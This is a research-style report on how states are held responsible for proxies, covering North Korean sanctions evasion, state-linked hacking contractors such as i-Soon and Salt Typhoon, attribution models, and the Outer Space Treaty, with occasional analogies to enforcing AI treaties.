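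North Korean IT workers are harder to detect than tankers because they take remote jobs with foreign companies under false or borrowed identities. Most of their pay goes to the North Korean government. The Panel's last report cited one government's estimate that they earned between $250 million and $600 million a year. The employer may be an American company that doesn't know who it has hired, but if the worker is in China, China must send the worker home.

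### Dandong Hongxiang

Ma Xiaohong, a businesswoman in Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, ran Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, which traded mainly with North Korea. On 26 September 2016, American prosecutors announced criminal charges against Ma, the company and three of its managers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals and China-Based Company Charged with Using Front Companies*.

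Many international sellers want payment in dollars, and a dollar transfer between two foreign companies normally passes through a bank in the United States. In August 2009 the US Treasury cut off Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank with an office in Dandong, from the American financial system. *United States of America v. Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development Co. Ltd*, a 2019 US Department of Justice indictment, alleges that the company's managers then set up or bought at least 22 front companies in places such as Hong Kong, the Seychelles and the British Virgin Islands, and opened accounts for them at 12 Chinese banks.

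In December 2009 the North Korean bank hired Dandong Hongxiang to pay for $6.85 million of refined sugar. The contract called the company "the agent of the North Korean party". The same month a front company paid about $500,000 to a fertiliser seller in Singapore. The money went from China Merchants Bank in Shenzhen through accounts in the United States, where the banks saw only one trading company paying another. Dandong Hongxiang's dollar transfers through American banks grew from about $1.3 million in the three years before the ban to about $110 million between 2011 and 2014. The company had a good reason to take the risk, because it charged the North Korean bank's customers much higher prices than its other customers.

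No jury had tested these allegations when prosecutors published them, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Ching (2016) reported in *Chinese Company Charged with Facilitating North Korea Money Laundering* that Chinese authorities were also investigating the company over its links with the same bank. The Chinese government has published little about the outcome.

A claim against China would have been much harder to prove than the case against the company. The charges were for breaking American sanctions, so the prosecutors did not need to show that China had broken a UN resolution. The conduct they described ended in September 2015, and the UN did not put the North Korean bank on its own sanctions list until March 2016. Sugar and fertiliser were not on the UN's list of banned goods. An accuser could have relied on broader duties, such as a 2013 rule that states must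 prevent financial services that could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes, but would then have had to show what Chinese regulators knew.

There was also little to link the company's conduct to the Chinese state. In a presentation, Dandong Hongxiang listed Chinese commerce ministry projects to aid North Korea among its customers, but a government that hires a company to deliver aid does not necessarily direct its other business. The instructions described in the indictment came from people affiliated with the North Korean government. If the company acted on those instructions, its conduct may well have been attributable to North Korea, much as the work of the German engineers was attributable to Egypt.

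The United States also had a political reason to avoid accusing China, whose vote it needed for each new round of UN sanctions. The Security Council adopted another round two months later.

### Banco Delta Asia

Eleven years earlier, in September 2005, the US Treasury had acted against a bank instead of a trader. It declared Banco Delta Asia, a small private bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern" and accused it of handling money from North Korean counterfeiting and smuggling, which the bank denied. The Treasury needed reasonable grounds for this step, not a conviction. It also proposed a rule that would stop American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia.

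Depositors rushed to take out their money. Macau's government took over the bank's management and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. Banks elsewhere, including in China, then dropped North Korean customers because they feared losing their own access to dollars. North Korea stayed away from talks on its nuclear programme for about a year and demanded its money back. Washington agreed to this in 2007, but by then commercial banks were so wary of the money that it went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank.

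The UN Security Council had imposed no sanctions on North Korea in September 2005, so Macau had none to enforce. The effect came entirely from the dollar's importance, and the United States achieved it without making a legal claim against any state.

The United States could have threatened Dandong Hongxiang's 12 banks in the same way. Instead it asked a court for the money in 25 accounts and said it was not accusing the banks of any wrongdoing. The prosecutors may have lacked evidence that the banks knew whom they were serving. But cutting off a bank as large as China Merchants Bank would also have hurt many customers with no connection to North Korea, and Beijing could have retaliated. When the Treasury did cut off a Chinese bank over North Korea in 2017, it chose the Bank of Dandong, a small regional lender. The 2016 penalties therefore probably fell on Ma's company partly because penalizing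 it carried less risk than cutting off a large bank.

China responded to the charges by saying that it opposes the use of domestic law for "long arm jurisdiction" over Chinese companies and individuals, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China opposes to U.S. charges against Chinese companies* (2016). China and Russia generally hold that sanctions need the Council's approval. This is too broad, because a state may refuse to let foreigners use its banks unless a treaty obliges it to, as an ordinary act of retorsion. Criminal charges need a link to the country that brings them, and the prosecutors relied on the payments having passed through New Jersey. That link is real but rather weak, since neither buyer nor seller was there. Because so much trade is in dollars, it would also let American courts reach businesses almost anywhere. China's objection would be stronger if the United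 States punished a Chinese company for a deal that had no connection to the country.

### The end of the Panel of Experts

The Panel included experts from the United States, South Korea, China and Russia, and it agreed its reports by consensus. According to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025), Moscow and Beijing used their seats on the Panel and their veto in the sanctions committee to keep violations by Russian and Chinese companies out of public reports. But any finding that was published had survived objections from the governments most likely to dispute it.

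The sanctions have no expiry date, but the Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year, and for 14 years it did so unanimously. Before the 2024 vote on renewal, China proposed that the committee endorse each report before it went to the Council, according to *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Since the committee decides by consensus, any one member could then have held up a report. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to lapse each year unless the Council renewed them. The United States offered smaller concessions, including a confidential midterm report and a readiness to review the sanctions within about a year.

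On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate for the Panel of Experts that assisted the UN sanctions committee. Thirteen Security Council members voted for the renewal and China abstained. The Russian representative said that the Panel printed biased information, analysed newspaper headlines and relied on poor-quality photos, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The American representative said Russia vetoed the renewal because the Panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. The South Korean representative said the veto was "almost comparable to destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

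The Russian complaint has some basis, because the Panel could not search a port or a bank and depended on information from governments and published sources. But that had been true for 14 years, and Russia had voted for every renewal in that time. The American explanation is more convincing, because Russia was now accused of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

The veto ended the investigations but not the sanctions. Every state must still impound ships and send North Korean workers home. The sanctions committee also still exists, but it had no chair in August 2026 because Council members could not agree on who should chair their committees that year (Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026)).

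### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military support for Russia. North Korea had supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. Because this trade was between two governments, nobody needed to argue about whether a state was responsible.

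The second report, in October 2025, covered IT workers and cryptocurrency theft. The team estimated that North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) ranks the report among the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber activities and notes that it drew on intelligence from private companies as well as governments.

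MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. If these figures are right, the other countries together had no more than about 1,300 of the workers. China and Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, hosted about 98 percent, even though the Council had ordered states to send North Korean workers home by 2019.

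China usually replies that it carries out the Council's resolutions. MSMT's finding that 10,000 to 20,000 workers left China between 2023 and 2025 is some evidence for this. But about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and a government trying to meet the 2019 deadline would not have let them in.

The allegations against Russia are more serious. According to MSMT, the Russian government created a scheme that gives the workers student visas to disguise them as students, and some of these workers make military drones in Tatarstan. MSMT also reports that Russia Post, the state-owned postal company, worked with a North Korean intelligence agency to bring workers in. An accuser would not need to show that the government used its ownership to direct the company, because Russia had to send the workers home regardless of who brought them in. Issuing the visas would also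 be an act of Russian state organs.

The evidence is weaker than such exact totals suggest. The highest estimate is almost three times the lowest, and much of the information comes from the participating governments, which do not publish all their intelligence. MSMT acknowledges that it cannot independently verify every media report it cites, though it expresses high confidence in its conclusions. The uncertainty matters less for the legal question, because even 20,000 workers in China would be a breach unless nearly all of them had exemptions.

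### When the accusers run the monitoring

The eleven governments have been blunter than the Panel could be. *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), their announcement as copied on the sanctions website Mr. Sanctions, accuses "other countries" as well as North Korea of systematic evasion. No Russian or Chinese expert could remove that accusation, but nobody with an interest in challenging the findings tested them before publication either, and 38 North expected this loss of internal challenge to make the findings less persuasive.

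A court, too, would probably treat a report by eleven governments that support the sanctions as one side's evidence, given the weight that independence carried in the Bosnian case. Photographs, payrolls and visa records could still persuade a judge, but only if the governments were willing to produce them.

The team tried to make up for this by notifying 35 countries before it published the report on workers and giving them a chance to respond. It then printed the replies it considered new and substantive. This is fairer than giving no notice, but the team making the accusations still decides which parts of the replies readers see.

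The team's omissions are also harder to interpret. 38 North pointed out that many members trade heavily with China, and that the United States might treat Russian companies leniently to protect ceasefire talks over Ukraine. The team has reported on Russia, so its members have not simply avoided the subject, but a company could be missing from those reports either because it is innocent or for diplomatic reasons. The Panel's reports had similar omissions because they required consensus.

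The loss of cooperation from neutral countries may be greater. The Panel could ask a government for shipping or company records in the name of the Security Council. The MSMT can also ask, but a government that wants to stay out of the dispute can ignore it. 38 North expected most neutral governments to ignore it, but thought multinational companies would be more receptive because they have more to fear from American sanctions. Security Council Report says some Council members also appear to feel that the team lacks the authority of a UN body, and suggests that the team widen its membership and be more open about its methods. Adding a few members with no stake in the dispute would probably improve its credibility more than adding several more American allies.

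North Korea has used the weakness, calling the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026)). In late October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union issued another statement, welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers. North Korea dismissed the statement as a "strategic failure" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). The same group of governments now largely gathers the evidence, announces the violations and imposes the penalties.

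It is uncertain whether evasion has grown as a result. In June 2026 a human rights group in Seoul said that North Korea's banned coal exports had recovered without UN oversight, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). But Russia and North Korea also became allies in these years, which would have weakened enforcement even with the Panel in place. The Panel had also not stopped six years of excess oil imports.

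The Panel was easy to abolish because its mandate ran out each spring unless the Council renewed it. Russia could not have lifted the sanctions alone, because that required a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. If an AI treaty's inspectorate needed yearly renewal by consensus, any party under investigation could end the inspections by blocking renewal, while the limits on computing power stayed formally in force.

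## Hackers working for governments, and plausible deniability

Governments often use private hackers to spy on or disrupt other countries, then deny any connection when the victim complains. The victim must show both who carried out the operation and that it counts as the government's act.

Technical attribution used to be the main obstacle. Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016), notes that as late as 2002 the White House's cyber security adviser admitted having no evidence that tied another state to a particular attack. By 2012 the US defence secretary was warning attackers that his country could locate them. Legal attribution hasn't become as much easier, because investigators can know a hacker's name and employer without knowing who gave the orders.

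### Contractors, allies and tolerated criminals

In *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), the policy researcher Tim Maurer describes three relationships between governments and hackers. Under delegation, a government gives hackers a task and supervises them closely. Maurer's model case is the United States, where Cyber Command screens its contractors and has some of them work in the same building as its staff. Under orchestration, a government gives money, training or other help to hackers who already share its aims, and controls them more loosely.

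The third relation is toleration, which Maurer calls "sanctioning". The government knows what the hackers are doing and lets them continue. Mannan (2020) stresses in *Projecting Power*, a review of Maurer's book, that governments move between the three relations. In Maurer's account, China tolerated patriotic hackers in the 1990s, later organised some of them into militia units and has tried to tighten its control since about 2013.

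When a state delegates hacking, an accuser would look for evidence of instructions or effective control. Maurer places delegation above the thresholds for both effective and overall control, and a review on Lawfare, an American legal website, says that delegation presumes effective control. But a contract with a company doesn't prove effective control, because the company can also hack for its own purposes.

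Maurer puts orchestration below both thresholds. The hacks would then not be the state's acts, but the state would still be responsible for its support if giving it broke a rule. His example is Iran, where the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces, gave resources to hackers who had been politically active on their own. Hackers working for the Guards broke into the computers of a dam about 20 miles outside New York City. If an officer chose that target and told them to attack it, the intrusion was Iran's act, even if the relationship was otherwise loose.

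The boundary with overall control is also less clear than Maurer suggests. Mačák thinks a state would probably have overall control of a group of hackers if it supplied them with its own software and coordinated their targets, but would still lack effective control.

An accuser cannot attribute hackers' acts to a government just because it tolerates the hackers. The accuser can only argue that the government failed to take reasonable steps against them, which assumes that it had a duty to do so.

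Whether a state is responsible for a company's hacking depends little on the company's legal form. American prosecutors allege that Chosun Expo, founded as a joint venture between North and South Korea, became a front for the North Korean government. It employed Park Jin Hyok, whom they charged in 2018 over hacks that included the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. A political attaché watched the staff, but the company also did ordinary programming for paying customers. That work might keep the company from counting as a state organ, which would require complete dependence on the state. But North Korea would still be responsible for the theft if its government had ordered it.

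### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 of the International Law Commission's text lists three grounds, instructions, direction and control, but lawyers often treat the last two as a single test. Mačák argues that they are separate, and his best evidence is the drafting history. A 1974 draft covered only people acting "on behalf of" the state. In 1998 James Crawford, then in charge of the project, proposed instructions or "direction and control". The drafting committee changed "and" to "or" so that accusers would not have to prove both.

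**Instructions** must concern the particular operation and be given to someone who is subordinate to the state at that moment. Neither a general appeal to patriotic hackers nor a shared goal is enough. Before the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, Ayatollah Khomeini had urged young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States, but the International Court of Justice did not treat this as authority to seize the embassy.

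An official who urges citizens to attack a neighbour's networks is acting for the state. But international law has no general ban on encouraging others to break it, so the appeal is not clearly a breach. Giving deliberately vague orders to a subordinate is riskier, because the state may be responsible for how the subordinate interprets them.

**Direction** could be the most useful test for hired hackers. Mačák reads it as a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate, who may act without an express order each time. Threats or inducements, including payment, would be evidence of such a relationship. He applies this test to Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. Separate teams reportedly wrote parts of it without knowing the whole plan, and some may have belonged to criminal organisations. If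 so, they probably received more continuing guidance than the term "instructions" covers, but worked too independently to be under effective control.

This reading has little support. It relies on a footnote by Crawford, a remark by Bosnia's lawyer that nobody challenged in court, and a ruling in a trade dispute about memory chips. The International Court of Justice mentioned direction separately in the Bosnian case but did not define it.

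For **control**, Mačák accepts the strict test, effective control. The *Tadić* judges limited the looser test, overall control, to organised armed groups, and few groups of hackers have a chain of command. Critics say effective control makes it far too easy for governments to hide. Mačák replies that a looser test would make unfounded accusations easier, which could escalate a conflict.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives an example of the danger of blaming the wrong state. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into American military computers, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A strict legal test cannot prevent this kind of error in technical attribution, but a looser test would remove one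 of the checks on a government that is already convinced it knows the culprit.

### i-Soon and Salt Typhoon

In February 2024 an unknown person posted internal documents of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, on the code-sharing website GitHub. Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025) reports that the documents revealed extensive efforts, directed by the Chinese government, to break into foreign governments' computers. Accusers rarely get such records, because contractors normally have good reason to keep them secret.

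On 5 March 2025 American prosecutors announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals. Eight worked for the company i-Soon, and two were officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. According to the Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, and charged them roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The alleged victims included the US Defense Intelligence Agency, the New York State Assembly and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia. The ten defendants connected with i-Soon were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, so no trial had tested the allegations.

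Prosecutors say i-Soon carried out some hacks at the direct request of one of the ministries. If an accuser could prove this, those hacks would count as China's acts, because i-Soon was acting on instructions. In other cases, prosecutors say, the company broke in on its own initiative and then sold the stolen data to the ministries, or tried to.

The hacks in the second group are much harder to attribute. Buying the data is an act of the Chinese state, but a secret purchase does not acknowledge the hack or adopt it as the state's own. Mačák's idea of direction might cover these hacks, since regular payments are an inducement. However, a company that sells to 43 offices, and sometimes offers them data they had not asked for, looks more like an independent vendor than a subordinate.

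Even if every hack were attributable to China, it would be unclear whether China had broken international law. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime, and governments disagree about whether secretly entering a foreign computer system violates sovereignty. The prosecutors could avoid the question because American criminal law forbids such intrusions. If an AI restraint agreement banned the theft of AI models, a state that stole one would be in breach, but an accuser would still have to show who ordered the theft.

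Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for hackers who broke into telephone companies and other networks around the world. On 27 August 2025, 23 agencies from 13 countries linked three Chinese companies (Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie) to hacking that partly overlapped with Salt Typhoon's. The NSA (2025), the main American agency for electronic spying, described the hackers as sponsored by the Chinese government and said the companies supplied cyber products and services to the Ministry of State Security and the army.

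Britain put more of the blame on the companies. In the NCSC's *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign*, the head of Britain's cyber security agency criticised "the irresponsible behaviour of the named commercial entities". The agency also described a wider market of security companies, data brokers and hired hackers with links to Chinese intelligence.

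Neither announcement says that an official ordered a particular hack, and a company can supply a ministry without acting on its instructions. The US Treasury had used stronger words when it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe earlier in 2025. According to Kharon, which sells sanctions research, the Treasury said Sichuan Juxinhe had "direct involvement" in Salt Typhoon and "strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, but strong ties are not a legal test of state responsibility either.

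On 9 December 2025 Britain sanctioned i-Soon and another company, Integrity Tech. UK officials called it "almost certain" that this private market supports Chinese state-linked operations, in *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025). They said the attacks went against "agreed UN cyber principles", a weaker claim than saying China had broken international law. The UK government's sanctions notice (2025) relied on "reasonable grounds to suspect" i-Soon's involvement, a much lower standard of proof than the International Court of Justice would probably apply. China called the sanctions "political manipulation", according to Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025).

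The United States considered sanctioning the Ministry of State Security itself over Salt Typhoon but halted the plan in order to protect a trade truce with China, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) describes retaliation against state hackers as a lower priority for the administration than trade. As with Pakistan and the Khan network, US restraint is poor evidence of what the United States believed about the Chinese government's role.

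### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital, although Russia had warned it not to. Cyberattacks then cut Estonians off from banks, newspapers and government websites. On 1 May the foreign minister, Urmas Paet, wrote that "Russia is attacking Estonia". Another member of the government later admitted that Estonia did not have enough evidence to link the attacks to the Russian authorities.

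Maurer classes the case as toleration because, in his account, a pro-Russian youth movement carried out the attacks and the Russian government deliberately ignored them. In 2009 a member of Nashi, a youth movement loyal to the Kremlin, said publicly that he and others had taken part.

Russian agents also reportedly used online forums to urge patriotic hackers on. That would bring the case closer to orchestration, but the messages would still be a general appeal, not instructions. Some American scholars argued that proof of such incitement would make Russia responsible under the overall control test. This seems doubtful, since even that test requires more than encouragement.

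Russia's conduct after the attacks is better evidence. Estonia asked for help with its investigation under a legal assistance treaty, and Russia refused, saying that the treaty did not cover the request. Estonian courts convicted only one person, a student living in Estonia, and fined him. The refusal suggests that Russia did not want to find out who was behind the attacks, but it doesn't prove that Russia ordered them.

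### Colonial Pipeline in 2021

On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, an American company, and demanded a ransom. The company carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. It shut its pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million.

Three days after the attack, President Joe Biden said that American intelligence had no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but did have evidence that the attackers were in Russia. He said the Russian government had "some responsibility to deal with this". On 13 May he stressed that he did not believe the government was involved.

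Biden was separating attribution from the host state's own duty, much as the International Court of Justice did in *Corfu Channel*. In July, after another large ransomware attack, he told President Vladimir Putin that the United States expected Russia to act against such criminals if it received enough information about who they were. Russia could no longer claim ignorance once it had that information.

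Misha Glenny, a writer on cybercrime whom Mannan quotes, said the Russian security service had a very good idea of what was going on but did not care as long as the fraud stayed abroad.

In January 2022 Russia eventually arrested members of another ransomware gang, REvil, and an American official said that one of them was behind the attack on Colonial Pipeline. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and its cooperation with the United States largely ended. The arrests weaken any claim that Russia was unable to act earlier.

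Biden did not say whether he meant legal or political responsibility. He more likely meant political responsibility, because in the same year his government told the UN that it had not found enough evidence of a general legal duty of due diligence.

### Does due diligence bind states in cyberspace?

Groups of government experts reported to the UN on this question in 2013, 2015 and 2021. Their reports carry weight because experts from the United States, Russia and China all agreed to them. The reports are strict about proxies, which states "must not" use to commit internationally wrongful acts. But the reports do not define a proxy or loosen the tests of attribution, so an accuser must still meet the test in Article 8.

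The experts listed among their voluntary norms that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful acts online. The 2021 report says that a state that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it, but need not monitor everything on its networks. The 2015 report says that tracing an operation to a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusers should substantiate their claims.

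The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) goes further on states' duties over their territory. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, and it is influential but not an official text. It adopts the effective control test for private hackers, but it also treats due diligence as binding law, so a state must take all feasible measures to stop operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences.

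Most of the lawyers rejected a duty to monitor networks in advance. They also found no legal duty to publish evidence before responding to an attack.

Governments still disagree about whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia and Japan have said it does, while the United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted it. The sceptics point out that the UN experts wrote "should" and called the norm voluntary, which suggests that governments did not think existing law required it. They also argue that states have not acted out of a sense of legal duty often enough to create a binding rule.

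Supporters answer that *Corfu Channel* stated a general rule about territory, so it needs no special version for computers. Their argument is the stronger one, since a voluntary norm can exist alongside a binding rule on the same subject. But an accuser could not count on winning with it, and some of the governments most likely to complain about foreign hackers have already rejected it.

Mačák recommends relying on due diligence until governments agree on a looser test of control. One disadvantage, Mannan notes, is that a state that secretly ran an operation would be responsible only for failing to stop it.

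Governments can avoid the dispute by making a specific promise. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Such a promise covers support that falls well short of effective control, though the accuser must still prove that the government knew it was supporting theft.

### Whom deniability is meant to deceive

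The American government set out the idea of plausible deniability in a 1948 directive on covert operations. Planners were to hide the government's role so well that it could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if someone uncovered an operation. In 1975 a US Senate committee found that officials had extended the idea to conceal decisions by the president and senior staff.

Deniability can therefore protect a state from foreign governments, or a leader from voters and legislators at home. Michael Poznansky separates these purposes in *Revisiting Plausible Deniability* (2022) and asks how well covert action serves each. A leader's ignorance does not help the state legally if its own agency carried out the operation, as with the Mossad's campaign against the German engineers.

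Many denials convince hardly anyone. When soldiers without insignia entered Crimea in 2014, Russia at first denied they were Russian, but few foreign governments believed the denial. *Grey Is the New Black* (2018), by Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, argues that covert action has often been an open secret and that governments can benefit from this. An operation that everyone attributes to a state can intimidate its opponents, while the denial creates enough ambiguity to slow their response.

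The victim may also prefer the ambiguity. In the late 1990s, American investigators traced a large theft of government data to the Russian government, but according to Mačák the United States never officially accused Russia. A formal accusation would have created pressure to respond.

An unconvincing denial also helps a state legally, because the state avoids the acknowledgement that would make private conduct its own under Article 11, and the accuser has to prove everything else.

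It is less clear that governments need proxies for hacking. In *Honing Cyber Attribution* (2016), Canfil points out that people normally delegate work to specialists who do it better. If military and intelligence agencies are the more capable hackers, governments must have another reason to use outsiders. In *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), Canfil doubts that deniability is still a good enough reason and argues that using proxies in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile.

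This doubt is well founded. A government's own hackers would have been just as anonymous as a proxy if the victim cannot trace the operation at all. If the victim can trace it, the proxy's invoices, messages and employees may lead back to the government, as i-Soon's leaked files did. Proxies help a government most when the victim can identify the hackers but cannot prove who instructed them. The effective control test also protects a government best in that situation.

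Governments also hire outsiders for reasons other than deniability. Mannan mentions a shortage of skilled recruits, lower costs and the hope that hackers with official work will leave the government's own computers alone. Some of i-Soon's 43 customers may have lacked hackers of their own, and the company also trained police staff to hack without its help. But prosecutors allege that the two ministries used private companies in a way that obscured the ministries' involvement, so deniability was probably at least part of the reason.

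### How one suspect gives cover to others

A denial is more believable if somebody else could have done it. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem, with several potential attackers and one defender. It works as follows:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity. That attacker compares the gain from attacking with the added risk of retaliation.
2. The defender receives a signal, meaning all the evidence available. It may miss a real attack, report one that never happened or point to the wrong attacker.
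3. The defender estimates each suspect's probability of guilt from the signal and from how often each suspect tends to attack.
4. The defender retaliates if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of hitting an innocent party. If that cost is 1 and the benefit of retaliating is *y*, the probability of guilt must be above 1 − *y*.

Suppose two suspects, A and B, get equally many opportunities to attack, and their attacks look identical. The defender never has false alarms and retaliates against anyone more than 40 percent likely to be guilty. If both suspects use half of their opportunities, each is 50 percent likely to be behind any detected attack, and both face retaliation. If A starts to use every opportunity, A's probability of guilt rises to two-thirds and B's falls to one-third. B no longer faces retaliation, so B attacks more often as well.

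Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and some may attack more. This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how the attackers compare with each other. If all of them doubled their attacks, none would look less suspicious than before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, or stable pattern of attacks and retaliation.

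This also gives attackers a reason to imitate each other. American officials said that Russian military intelligence made its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look North Korean. The model predicts that attackers will imitate those who are already aggressive or whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to them is especially convincing.

### When better detection makes things worse

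Baliga and colleagues illustrate the risk with an invented case in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who did it. At first, Iran fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks, and the other two-thirds produce evidence that points to Israel. A third of Saudi attacks produce the same evidence, a third are unmistakably Saudi, and a third go undetected.

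Israel uses 80 percent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses 50 percent. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran can be about 76 percent sure that Israel was responsible, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected attacks look Saudi. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt now makes it only about 38 percent likely, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt falls to about 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and both countries attack whenever they can.

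A second example has a single attacker and a defender who needs to be at least 50 percent sure. The attacker uses a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then learns to detect a trace that proves the attacker's guilt, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. When a warning comes without the trace, the defender's confidence drops from 50 to 40 percent because a false alarm now seems more likely. The attacker can therefore take more risks, and in the new equilibrium it uses a third of its opportunities.

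In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks that the defender can reliably trace to the attacker. Missing an attack can even be better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party, because misleading evidence weakens every later accusation.

In the model, adding a more destructive option for responding always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an uncertain defender will be tempted to use the milder option instead. Sanctions on companies such as i-Soon may have this effect if governments choose them over measures against the ministries that hired the companies. The sanctions may still be the better choice in practice, since the model leaves out much of the danger of escalation.

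Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender deters more attacks by committing to a policy in advance. The best policy can require less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous and more against the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

The model makes the strong assumptions that attackers know how good the defender's detection is and that a defender who is certain of the culprit always wants to retaliate. The halted American sanctions over Salt Typhoon suggest that governments sometimes hold back for reasons other than doubt about the culprit. The examples from real cyber operations fit the argument but do not test it statistically.

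A similar problem could arise under an AI restraint agreement, where inspectors who found an illegal cluster might not know whether a company had acted alone or on its government's orders. If companies often broke a computing cap for profit, inspectors would have less reason to suspect the government. A government that wanted to cheat could then plausibly blame a company. Stricter enforcement against ordinary corporate violations would make that excuse less plausible.

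## Treaties that make states answer for companies: space and the deep seabed

A government can disown the hackers it hires because the accuser has to prove who gave the orders. States can reduce that problem by writing a special rule into a treaty. On the usual reading, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state responsible for whatever its companies do in space. The milder rules on deep-seabed mining require a state to take reasonable steps to make its companies comply, and make it liable only if it fails to take them.

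### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

UNOOSA's *International Space Law* (2025), a UN collection of space treaties, contains the text of Article VI, which is only three sentences long.

The first sentence of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each party responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. The party must also make sure these activities conform to the treaty, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit and weapons tests on the Moon, among other things.

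Under the second sentence, the activities of non-governmental entities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". States usually comply through a licensing system. But the treaty does not specify which state is "appropriate" or how closely it must supervise a company.

Under the third sentence, if an international organisation operates in space, both the organisation and those of its members that have joined the treaty are responsible. Governments therefore cannot avoid the rules by acting through a joint agency.

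Article VII separately makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if the state launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility used. Under a 1972 convention, these launching states must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if they were not at fault, but they must pay for damage in orbit only if they were at fault. A state may therefore owe compensation for a falling satellite even if nobody broke a rule.

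### A Soviet draft and an American amendment

The Soviet Union originally wanted to keep private companies out of space. The United States already had a private space industry, since the telephone company AT&T had sponsored the satellite Telstar 1 in July 1962. The two sides compromised by letting companies operate in space but making governments responsible for them. This compromise first appeared in a UN declaration of December 1963, and the Soviet draft of the treaty included it again.

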